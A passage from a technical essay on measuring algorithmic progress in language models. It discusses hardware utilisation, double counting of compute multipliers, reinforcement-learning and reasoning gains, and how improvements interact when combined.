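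The highest utilisation figures come from small systems. *Quartet II*'s 16-bit run reached 92 per cent on a single GPU, which had no other chips to wait for. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives 48 to 52 per cent on four H100s for models of 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Utilisation was substantially lower for the family's smallest model, where fixed costs such as starting each kernel took up more of each training step, and it fell again at 6 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 per cent on 128 H100s.

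The large runs in the table are from NVIDIA (Megatron-LM, whose figure is for one chip), Google (PaLM), ByteDance (MegaScale) and Meta (Llama).

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | up to 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

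There is no clear upward trend, and the highest figure is less than twice the lowest. Some recent runs have much lower figures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for the main training of a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. The figure fell to 13.7 per cent when the developers trained the model on passages of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7 per cent at 512,000. Part of that fall probably arises because the counting rule leaves out the FLOP for comparing tokens in attention. These were about 2 per cent of the total in the main training, but they grow with passage length.

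Reported utilisation also depends on other counting choices. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run whose reported utilisation rose from 26 to 33 per cent once its developers counted this repeated work, though the run went no faster. The Llama 4 figure compares a run in 8-bit arithmetic with the chip's 16-bit peak. It would be about 20 per cent against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. A difference of a few percentage points between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one has better kernels.

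### The ceiling and double counting

Utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so a run at 40 per cent can gain at most 2.5x from raising it, as long as the hardware and number format stay the same. Five improvements of 1.2x would use up almost all of that gain. The practical limit is lower, because even a well-tuned matrix multiplication doesn't reach the advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* gives the achievable rate of an H100 as 794.5 trillion FLOP per second, against an official 989 trillion. With that limit, a run at 40 per cent can gain only about 2x. Lower precision raises the peak itself, but this gain is also limited because a number needs at least one bit.

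This ceiling is central to Steven Byrnes's account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that optimising for one fixed set-up might give 20x over a careless first version, and perhaps 3x over a version that already has months of work behind it, but he doesn't believe it can keep giving 10x every two years. He argues that much of the work only keeps utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. The published figures fit this description. A V100 running at 30 per cent of its 16-bit peak of about 125 trillion FLOP per second did under 40 trillion, while an H100 at 40 per cent does almost 400 trillion. Engineers had to feed each chip data ten times as fast and connect thousands of chips, while utilisation rose only from 30 to 40 per cent.

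Byrnes thinks that people often count such work twice. Suppose a company trains at 60 per cent utilisation and then doubles its number of chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster cut utilisation to 40 per cent, and engineers bring it back to 60. The company might claim a 1.5x gain from better software. An analyst who multiplied that by the 2x increase in chips would get 3x, although the cluster does only twice as much useful work as before. Crediting the software with 1.5x is correct only if the extra chips are credited with the gain they would have produced without it, which is 2 × 40/60, or 1.33x.

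New number formats can cause the same mistake. In Byrnes's second example, a company buys chips that support lower precision and adapts its training code to use that precision, which lowers its costs by a factor of 1.3. The company may call this an algorithmic gain, while a forecaster who tracks peak FLOP per dollar of new chips has already counted it as a hardware gain.

Byrnes suspects that some of the compute multipliers in Amodei's essay involve double counting of this kind, though he is interpreting a short passage and says he has no experience of training language models. The ceiling on utilisation holds whether or not he is right about Amodei, so forecasters shouldn't extrapolate past gains in utilisation as if they were gains in learning efficiency.

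### Longer contexts and larger models

Comparing the GPU time that the old and new methods need misses some of what this work achieves, because the old method often couldn't handle long passages at all. One table of attention scores in 16-bit numbers takes about 134 megabytes at 8,192 tokens, the maximum for Llama 3, and about 33 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, the limit for Llama 3.1. Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own table. Standard attention also stores a second table of the same size for the weights, so at 128,000 tokens a single head would fill most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. FlashAttention's extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the passage.

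Dao and colleagues found that longer passages also made models better, improving GPT-2's perplexity by 0.7 and raising scores on classifying long documents by 6.4 points. Their model was the first Transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a yes-or-no test with inputs of 16,000 tokens, and it got 61.4 per cent correct. No amount of extra chip time on short passages would have let the older models process the whole input, so the compute multiplier for this task is undefined.

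Skarupke partly credits longer contexts to several other changes, including smaller data types, better ways of splitting passages between GPUs, and attention designs that store fewer keys and values. Byrnes agrees that such innovations are probably very important and puts them in a separate category from optimisations with a ceiling, but he couldn't find a way to quantify them. A developer may therefore work on kernels for a year without changing utilisation, yet become able to train a model that was previously impossible.

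## Reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use

Data, architecture, optimisers and kernels all affect pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can then improve the model by training it further (post-training) and by letting it use more computation on each answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A list of pretraining gains would leave out most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5.

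### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The developer chooses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model generates several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward. The optimiser then makes attempts rewarded above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer.

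Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. A typical experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 64 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to update the parameters. Improvements that speed up generation can therefore be more useful here than in pretraining. If a new attention design doubled the speed of generation, 32 GPUs could generate enough attempts for the same 16, and the job would need 48 GPUs instead of 80, a saving of 1.67x. Multi-query attention has a pretraining multiplier of about 1x, but it could save a lot of compute here.

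Reinforcement learning used to account for a small part of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. They report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable growth trend.

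### Converting the gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the post-training techniques they surveyed improve performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would. They also estimated how much each technique multiplies the computation needed per answer.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
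| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | over 20x | 1x |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9x | 10x |
| A program that runs the model as an agent | over 10x | about 80x |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the best | over 26x | 200x |

These are historical figures for much weaker models. The one-time training cost was typically below 1 per cent of the original training compute.

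In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to whole models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for one family of models, found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from. For o1 and GPT-4o, the ratio was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

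The comparison is meant to keep the underlying model the same and training compute nearly the same, since the reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more, but it doesn't control for the computation used per answer. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The two effects were about equal, so a 10x gain would split into two factors of about 3.2x. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers may explain part of the gain attributed to training.

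Another error works in the opposite direction and probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small. Newer models on the fitted curve also had better pretraining methods, and the curve includes that progress in the effect of compute, so compute looks more effective than it is. The gain from reasoning also varies between tasks. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models barely improved on a test of fiction writing. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so an average over them probably overstates the benefit for other work.

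### When inference uses up the saving

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet output 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

Suppose an ordinary model would need 10 times the training compute to match a reasoning model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, it would have about 3.2 times the parameters and use about 3.2 times the compute per token. Suppose also that the reasoning model generates 15 times as many tokens per answer, and that training it takes 1 unit of compute, the same amount it would use over its lifetime if it gave only short answers. With reasoning, it uses 1 + 15 = 16 units in total. The larger model uses 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 units, so the reasoning model uses more compute overall despite the 10x saving in training. With half as many answers, the totals are 8.5 and 11.6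 units, and the reasoning model uses less compute.

This comparison leaves out the compute used for reasoning training and the extra compute that attention needs as outputs get longer, which both favour the larger model. But developers can switch reasoning off for easy questions. When the gain from reasoning is very large, an ordinary model that matches the reasoning model may also be impossible to train. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough data for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the developer xAI.

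*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to use, although the price of any fixed level of performance fell quickly. Differences in inference compute also complicate comparisons across years. In a discussion of the post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one contributor suggests that if inference compute can replace training compute, comparing models that use very different amounts of inference compute may be improper.

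### Faster learning and higher ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to do reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured its pass rate, the share of correct attempts on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.) For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fitted values are A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid of about 2,500 GPU-hours. On that curve, the model has made 97 per cent of its possible gain by 16,000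 GPU-hours.

Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed to reach a pass rate R:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

If a new method halves C_mid and changes nothing else, it needs half the compute to reach each pass rate R, a compute multiplier of 2x. Changing B also gives a multiplier, but its size varies with the pass rate.

A higher ceiling can't be expressed this way. In one test, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. If it changed nothing else, and R₀ were 0.3 and B were 2, the multiplier would be 1.3x at a pass rate of 0.40, 2.3x at 0.50 and 4.4x at 0.515. From 0.52 upwards there is no multiplier, because the old method can't reach those pass rates with any amount of compute.

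Changes that raise the ceiling can look bad in short tests. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on output length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but C_mid rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. A larger batch had almost the same effect. A team that tested these changes for only 2,000 GPU-hours would probably have rejected both.

To check their final recipe, they ran leave-one-out ablations, reverting one component at a time to its older version and training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The variants' ceilings all fell within 0.02 of each other, about the difference between repeat runs of the same recipe, so the components mainly affected speed. For example, B was 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with an older loss function called DAPO.

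The 32-bit change, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 on its own, made little difference in these tests, probably because it overlaps with ScaleRL's newer loss function, CISPO. The GPUs that generate attempts and those that update the model use different kernels, which round slightly differently. Each update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities calculated for the same token, so small mismatches can disrupt learning. DAPO is sensitive to these mismatches, while CISPO is more robust, so more precise arithmetic helps less once a developer has switched to CISPO, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model. The 32-bit change still helped in a larger mixture of experts.

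The line between the two kinds of improvement isn't always clear. Khatri and colleagues say in their main text that a better way of coordinating the two groups of GPUs mostly improves speed, but in an appendix they say it raises the ceiling too. Ceilings are also hard to estimate from short runs. In Khatri and colleagues' largest run, though, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

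*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported less clear-cut results. It compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Over 200 training steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both formulas were less reliable on coding and planning benchmarks than on mathematics. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from a short run whether a change raises the ceiling or only speeds up learning.

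### Dependence on the base model

Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1.6 per cent of problems get at least one correct attempt in 16. That share rises to 15 per cent when the chance is 1 per cent, and to 81 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Better pretraining can therefore make the same reinforcement learning far more productive. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The larger model's performance ceiling was 0.71.

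Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages in a controlled experiment. They used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, for 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the pass rate followed

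pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where C is again reinforcement learning compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The function f rises as pretraining loss falls.

The value of g rose with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size. It would have been the same for every base model if pretraining and reinforcement learning contributed independent factors to effective compute, and the pass rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In the fitted results, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose, from about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one of 680 million. If the factors were independent, so that the score was a × log(pretraining compute) + b × log(reinforcement learning compute), the best share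 would be b/(a + b) at every budget.

Over this range, pretraining and reinforcement learning each make the other more effective, so multiplying their separate gains would underestimate the combined gain. The result depends on the test, since strong models were already close to their maximum score on easier puzzles and gained less from more reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same basic pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics, where checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. They tested only one model size and one pretraining run.

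Pretraining data also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at various points during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text started with higher scores on a set of competition problems but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain substantially larger. They measured gains in benchmark points, which don't convert directly into multipliers, and they changed both the amount of text and its content. Still, testing a corpus only on base models would miss part of the corpus's value.

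The gains from reinforcement learning can also overlap with those from inference compute. In Shen and colleagues' larger models, reinforcement learning raised the chance that a single attempt was right but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 was right. Extra pretraining often improved the second measure more. A developer who can generate 16 answers and check them would therefore gain much less from reinforcement learning than one who generates a single answer. Multiplying the gain from reinforcement learning by the gain from repeated attempts would count some of the improvement twice.

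The overlap isn't universal. Cheng and colleagues found that success within 1,024 attempts usually fell after reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics, but on a planning task called BoxNet it rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved success within 32 attempts when applied directly to the base model, but reduced it when applied after supervised fine-tuning.

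## What happens when improvements are tested together

The way pretraining and reinforcement learning strengthen each other is an example of an interaction. If several changes have separate compute multipliers m₁, m₂ and so on, and their measured joint multiplier is J, then

interaction = log J − (log m₁ + log m₂ + …)

The interaction is zero when the gains multiply exactly, negative when the joint gain is smaller than the product, and positive when it is larger. Base-2 logarithms measure it in doublings of compute. If two changes give 2x and 3x separately but 4x together, their interaction is log₂(4/6), or −0.58 doublings.

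### Reverting four changes at once

Gundlach and colleagues built what they call a Retro Transformer by reverting four parts of their modern Transformer to GeLU, sine-and-cosine positions, an older step-size schedule and LayerNorm after each layer. Multiplying the gains from ablating each part separately predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute than the Retro Transformer. The measured gain was 1.33x, an interaction of −1.42 doublings. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the 21.7x and 7.9x given earlier correspond to an interaction of −1.46 doublings.

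The second result adds little to the first. Gundlach and colleagues treated the change from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer as a single step of about 6x and multiplied it by the same 3.55x, so both predictions contain the same overestimate.

The size of that overestimate is uncertain. The 1.33x and 7.9x are distances between fitted scaling curves, but Gundlach and colleagues also report 2.7x and 5.9x from individual training curves in a footnote. Their separate ablations relied on individual runs too, so 2.7x seems the fairer figure to compare with 3.55x. The joint gain is then only 24 per cent below the product, an interaction of −0.39 doublings. The 7.9x also requires extrapolation, because the curves are fitted only to points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, and a Transformer reaches the loss at which it applies, 5.3, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

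Moving the normalisation gave a 1.87x gain by itself, which is larger than the fitted joint gain of 1.33x from all four changes. If both figures are right, a Transformer with the old normalisation needs 29 per cent less compute when its other three parts are also old. Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. The engine of a Model T, an early Ford, might run far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the parts around it don't suit it. Someone who measured progress in engines by making this swap would overestimate it.

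### Adding parts and removing parts

Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a new system, whereas researchers who publish an invention usually add it to an old system. The two procedures can give very different gains for the same change. Suppose an old system needs 4 units of compute to reach some target and a new system with two changes needs 1 unit. The gain measured for each change depends on how much compute a system with only one of the changes needs.

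| | Parts that support each other | Parts that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with only one change | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gain from each change, measured by removing it | 3x | 1.5x |
| Product of the two | 9x | 2.25x |
| Gain from each change, measured by adding it | 1.33x | 2.67x |
| Product of the two | 1.78x | 7.1x |
| Joint gain | 4x | 4x |

In the first column, each change is of little use without the other, so removing either one loses much of the gain. In the second, either change alone gives most of the gain. The joint gain of 4x is less than the product of the effects of removing each change in the first column, and less than the product of the effects of adding each change in the second. A joint gain below the product therefore means that the changes reinforce each other if researchers measured them by removing each from the new system, but that they overlap if researchers measured them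 by adding each to the old one.

For two changes, the interaction measured by adding them is exactly the negative of the interaction measured by removing them. In the first column, these are +1.17 and −1.17 doublings. The same holds for any number of changes that interact only in pairs, which gives a rough check on the Retro Transformer. If its four parts interact only in pairs, the gains from adding each one alone to it would multiply to J² divided by 3.55. With J = 2.7 this is 2.1x. With J = 1.33 it is 0.50x, which would mean that the changes, added singly, made the older design worse on the whole. That is hard to believe, since the field went on to adopt them, and is another reason to prefer the smaller shortfall.

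An older experiment from reinforcement learning shows overlap. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games by predicting the future reward from each possible action. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six published improvements to DQN. They scored each version by its median result across 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0 per cent and a human expert gets 100 per cent. DQN scored 79 per cent, and the combined version, called Rainbow, scored 223 per cent.

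One of the six was double Q-learning, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards. Adding it to DQN raised the score from 79 to 117 per cent, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference to the median. Hessel and colleagues suspect that another component already limits overestimation, because it predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average and confines that range to between −10 and 10.

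The totals show the same pattern. Judging by scores for versions with fewer improvements, five of the six separately added 23 to 85 points each, or 219 in all, while Rainbow gained 144 points from all six together. The sum is rough because some scores come from earlier papers, and points on this scale don't convert directly into compute multipliers. Removing either prioritised replay, which trains more often on surprising experiences, or multi-step learning, which uses the rewards from several steps at once, caused a large drop in score, so not every component overlapped with the rest. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Obando-Ceron and Castro argued in 2021 that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between the same components.

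### Five changes in sixteen combinations

Testing each change in many combinations with the others avoids having to choose between adding and removing changes. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible on/off combinations of five changes, using two random seeds for each. Every change is on in eight of these combinations and off in the other eight, and its effect is the difference between the average losses of the two groups. The models had about 51 million active parameters and were trained on 300 million tokens, using about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per run.

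Mixture-of-experts layers lowered the loss by an average of 0.098, but they also tripled the total number of parameters, so part of this gain may come from extra capacity. Muon lowered the loss by an average of 0.051, a hybrid design by 0.037, and extra normalisation by 0.019. The hybrid design replaces six of the eight attention layers with layers that keep earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Each effect differed by at most 0.004 between the two seeds.

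The interactions were small but repeatable. The largest was between Muon and the hybrid, whose benefits seem to overlap. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it. Experts and extra normalisation seem to help more together than their separate effects would suggest, as do experts and Muon. Across all ten pairs, some interactions increase the combined gain and others reduce it, and they nearly cancel. With Gundlach and colleagues' scaling constants, even the largest interaction changes the value of the other improvement in the pair by only about 1.15x, compared with roughly 3x for all five changes together.

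The fifth change was a gate on the output of attention, which Sengupta made room for by narrowing the feed-forward layers. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain baseline, but raised it by 0.002, within the margin of error, when averaged over the 16 combinations. A team that tested the gate alone would have adopted it, but on average would have gained nothing from it once other improvements were in place.

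The pairwise interactions don't explain this. Combining them with the average effects gives a predicted loss change of only about +0.001 from adding the gate to the baseline. The observed change of −0.019 differs from that by far more than the usual variation between repeat runs, which Sengupta puts at 0.0036. Interactions among three or more changes therefore probably matter, but running half of the combinations can't fully separate them from pairwise interactions. For example, the apparent overlap between Muon and the hybrid could be a three-way effect of the gate, extra normalisation and experts. Running all 32 combinations would distinguish the two.

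Small interactions are easy to miss without repeat runs. With only one seed, Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects and got a figure about six times too high. Using that estimate, only the effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid were distinguishable from zero. Programming errors can cause much larger false effects. During development, a faulty normalisation kernel leaked the next token to the model at one width, and the loss fell impossibly low. The fault had not shown up in tests on narrower models.

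### Combinations with a new optimiser

In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) claims that four architectural changes help more together than separately. They lowered the training loss of a 70-million-parameter model by 0.020, 0.002, 0.013 and 0.012 when added one at a time, a total of 0.047, and by 0.053 when added together. The evidence is weak because the excess is only 0.006 and Grigorev reports no repeat runs for these tests. The paper also gives two different losses for the model with all four changes and AdamW, 3.194 in one comparison and 3.250 in another. That difference is about nine times the claimed excess.

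A better-supported comparison combines Muon with a change to the network. The weight matrices in a language model tend to settle at a size that depends on the step size and weight decay, because noise in the gradients makes them grow while weight decay makes them shrink. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) added a learned scale factor for each row and column, so that the size of the matrices can adapt to the data. These scale factors are the multipliers in the title and are unrelated to compute multipliers. The team trained four versions of a model with about 500 million parameters on 200 billion tokens.

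| Optimiser | Average score without scale factors | With scale factors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 30.80 | 32.01 | 1.21 |
| Muon | 31.88 | 32.98 | 1.10 |

Switching from Adam to Muon alone raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 1.08 points, and the scale factors alone raised it by 1.21, for a sum of 2.29. Making both changes raised it by 2.18, so the average gains were nearly additive. The gains on individual benchmarks were less so. On MMLU, the scale factors added 1.15 points with Adam and nothing with Muon, while on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they added 0.75 with Adam and 2.61 with Muon. The close match between the averages may therefore be partly luck. Still, the model was trained on about 20 times as many tokens as Chinchilla's ratio would give, which is closer to commercial practice than most of these experiments.

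In Velikanov and colleagues' first attempts, the scale factors did nothing or made the model worse. Like most developers, the researchers capped the overall size of the gradient at each step. The scale factors had large gradients early in training, so the cap shrank the updates to every parameter. When the researchers excluded the scale factors from the calculation of that overall size, adding them improved the model. A team that missed this problem would have reported a harmful interaction between two methods that work well together.

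### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han ran the main public test of whether data and the rest of pretraining act as separate factors. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover architecture, optimiser, initialisation and learning-rate schedule, while the corpora run from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size in each case. Because losses on different corpora aren't comparable, they scored the models with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

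At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the oldest to the newest corpus gave a 12.0x gain, and moving from the oldest to the newest recipe gave 3.7x. Repetition probably explains little of the gain from data, because at Chinchilla's ratio a run of this size uses about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText. But the choice of benchmark probably matters a lot. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, and Patel and Han suspect that much of this material helps little with answering questions in ordinary English prose.

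The recipe gain depends on tuning. Patel and Han treated the peak step size as the main setting to tune. They searched for its best value at five combinations of model size and token count and used a formula to fill in the rest. The exception was OLMo-2, which came with recommended settings for small models. They warn that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars. Their shared set-up leaves out improvements in tokenisers. The runs were too small and the passages too short to show the full value of changes that keep large models stable.

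To test whether the gains were independent, Patel and Han scored all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted

score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

The fit explained 88 per cent of the variance, and they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. Their compute multipliers suggest otherwise. Recipes improved by 1.24x a year and corpora by 1.51x, but together they improved by 1.57x a year, not the 1.87x expected from multiplying the two rates. Over six years, the joint gain is about 15x, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x for corpora and 3.7x for recipes gives about 44x. The interaction therefore reduces the joint gain by about 1.6 doublings.

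Sampling error is unlikely to account for all of this gap. The top of the range for the joint rate gives 20x over six years, while multiplying the bottoms of the two separate ranges gives 26x. The range of budgets doesn't seem to be the cause either, because it spans a factor of 100, so a gain of 44x would have been measurable.

A nonlinear score scale can't by itself produce the gap, because a compute multiplier compares the budgets at which two systems reach the same score, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change those budgets. The scale could matter indirectly if Patel and Han measured the separate and joint gains at different scores and the true multipliers vary with compute. If scores level off near the top or bottom of their range, gains that multiply in compute will not add in points, so the additive fit could mislead in either direction.

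An additive fit can also explain most of the variance when the interaction is large. Suppose the score rises by one point for each doubling of effective compute. With the oldest recipe and corpus set at 0, the newest recipe alone scores 1.9, the newest corpus alone 3.6, and both together 3.9. An additive formula explains 94 per cent of the variance among these four scores, even though the joint gain in effective compute is only a third of the product of the separate gains. The fit is close because the large difference between the corpora accounts for most of the variance. An 88 per cent fit supports the weaker claim that a better corpus usually helps whichever recipe a developer uses. Some of the remaining 12 per cent is noise, since each combination had only one run.

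The meaning of the shortfall depends on what Patel and Han held fixed, which they don't state. If they compared corpora using the 2019 recipe and recipes using the 2019 corpus, the improvements overlap, and a developer who already had the newest corpus would gain only 15/12, or 1.25x, from the newest recipe. If they held the 2025 versions fixed instead, the improvements support each other, and the newest recipe would give 1.25x on the oldest corpus. They probably did not compare corpora using the oldest recipe and recipes using the newest corpus, because those gains would be successive steps from 2019 to 2025, and their product would equal the joint gain as long as the multipliers stayed constant with compute.

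Chance differences in parameters' starting values can also look like an interaction between data and architecture. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing some position-related terms from attention changed the benefit of a data treatment. Both networks used the same random seed, but the software drew random numbers in a different order for each, so 53 of the 140 parameter blocks they shared started with different values. When the researchers gave the shared blocks the same starting values, the estimated interaction went from −0.69 to +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. The smaller network, without those terms, was still worse overall.

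Sources of text within a corpus can interact too. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a formula for the loss with one term for each source and further terms for pairs of sources. Several sources looked unhelpful judging by their single terms but were useful in combination with others, especially general web text, so a team that judged each source separately might discard them.

### Dividing a joint gain between its parts

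When gains don't multiply, the credit for each change depends on the order in which developers make the changes. Suppose one change gives a 2x gain alone, another gives 3x, and the two together give 4x. If developers make the 2x change first, it gets credit for 2x and the other gets 4/2 = 2x. If they make the 3x change first, it gets credit for 3x and the other gets only 4/3 = 1.33x.

Shapley attribution, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, averages a change's contribution over every possible order. Because multipliers combine by multiplication, the average is taken over their logarithms:

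credit for the first change = √(2 × 1.33) = 1.63x

credit for the second change = √(3 × 2) = 2.45x

The two credits multiply to the joint gain of 4x. In their historical breakdown, Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler rule that shrinks the logarithm of every separate gain by the same proportion, which would give credits of 1.71x and 2.34x here. This rule needs only the separate gains and the total, while Shapley attribution needs a result for every combination of changes, or 32 results for five changes and 1,024 for ten.

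Neither rule predicts how much a developer will gain from a change. In the example, the first change gives a 2x gain to a developer who has neither change and a 1.33x gain to one who already has the second, so no developer gains exactly 1.63x.

Shapley attribution gives the same result for Patel and Han's experiment whether the unstated fixed partners were both from 2019 or both from 2025. If they were from 2019, the newest corpus gives a 12.0x gain when it is added first and 15/3.7, or about 4.1x, when it is added second. If they were from 2025, the two numbers are reversed. In both cases, the geometric average credits data with about 7.0x and the recipe with about 2.15x, so data still accounts for the larger share of the 15x.

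## Improvements whose value depends on scale

Most of these joint tests used little training compute. Some improvements help much more in a large run than in a small test, and others help less.

### When the scaling exponent changes

Suppose the reducible loss is A₁/C^p with an old method and A₂/C^q with a new one. To match an old-method run with budget C, the new method needs a different budget, C′. Setting A₂/C′^q equal to A₁/C^p and solving for C′ gives the multiplier:

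f(C) = C/C′ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the power of C is zero, so the multiplier f is constant. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for their modern Transformer, so f grows as C^0.28, or about 1.9x for each tenfold increase in compute.

Here, C is the LSTM's compute budget. If the Transformer's budget grows tenfold instead, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match its performance, so the multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4. The two fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM does better below that. A method that improves faster with scale can therefore do worse in a small enough test.

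Now suppose developers make two changes in succession. The first has the multiplier f₁, measured against the original method, and the second has f₂, measured against the method that already includes the first change. The combined multiplier is

f(C) = f₁(C) × f₂(C/f₁(C))

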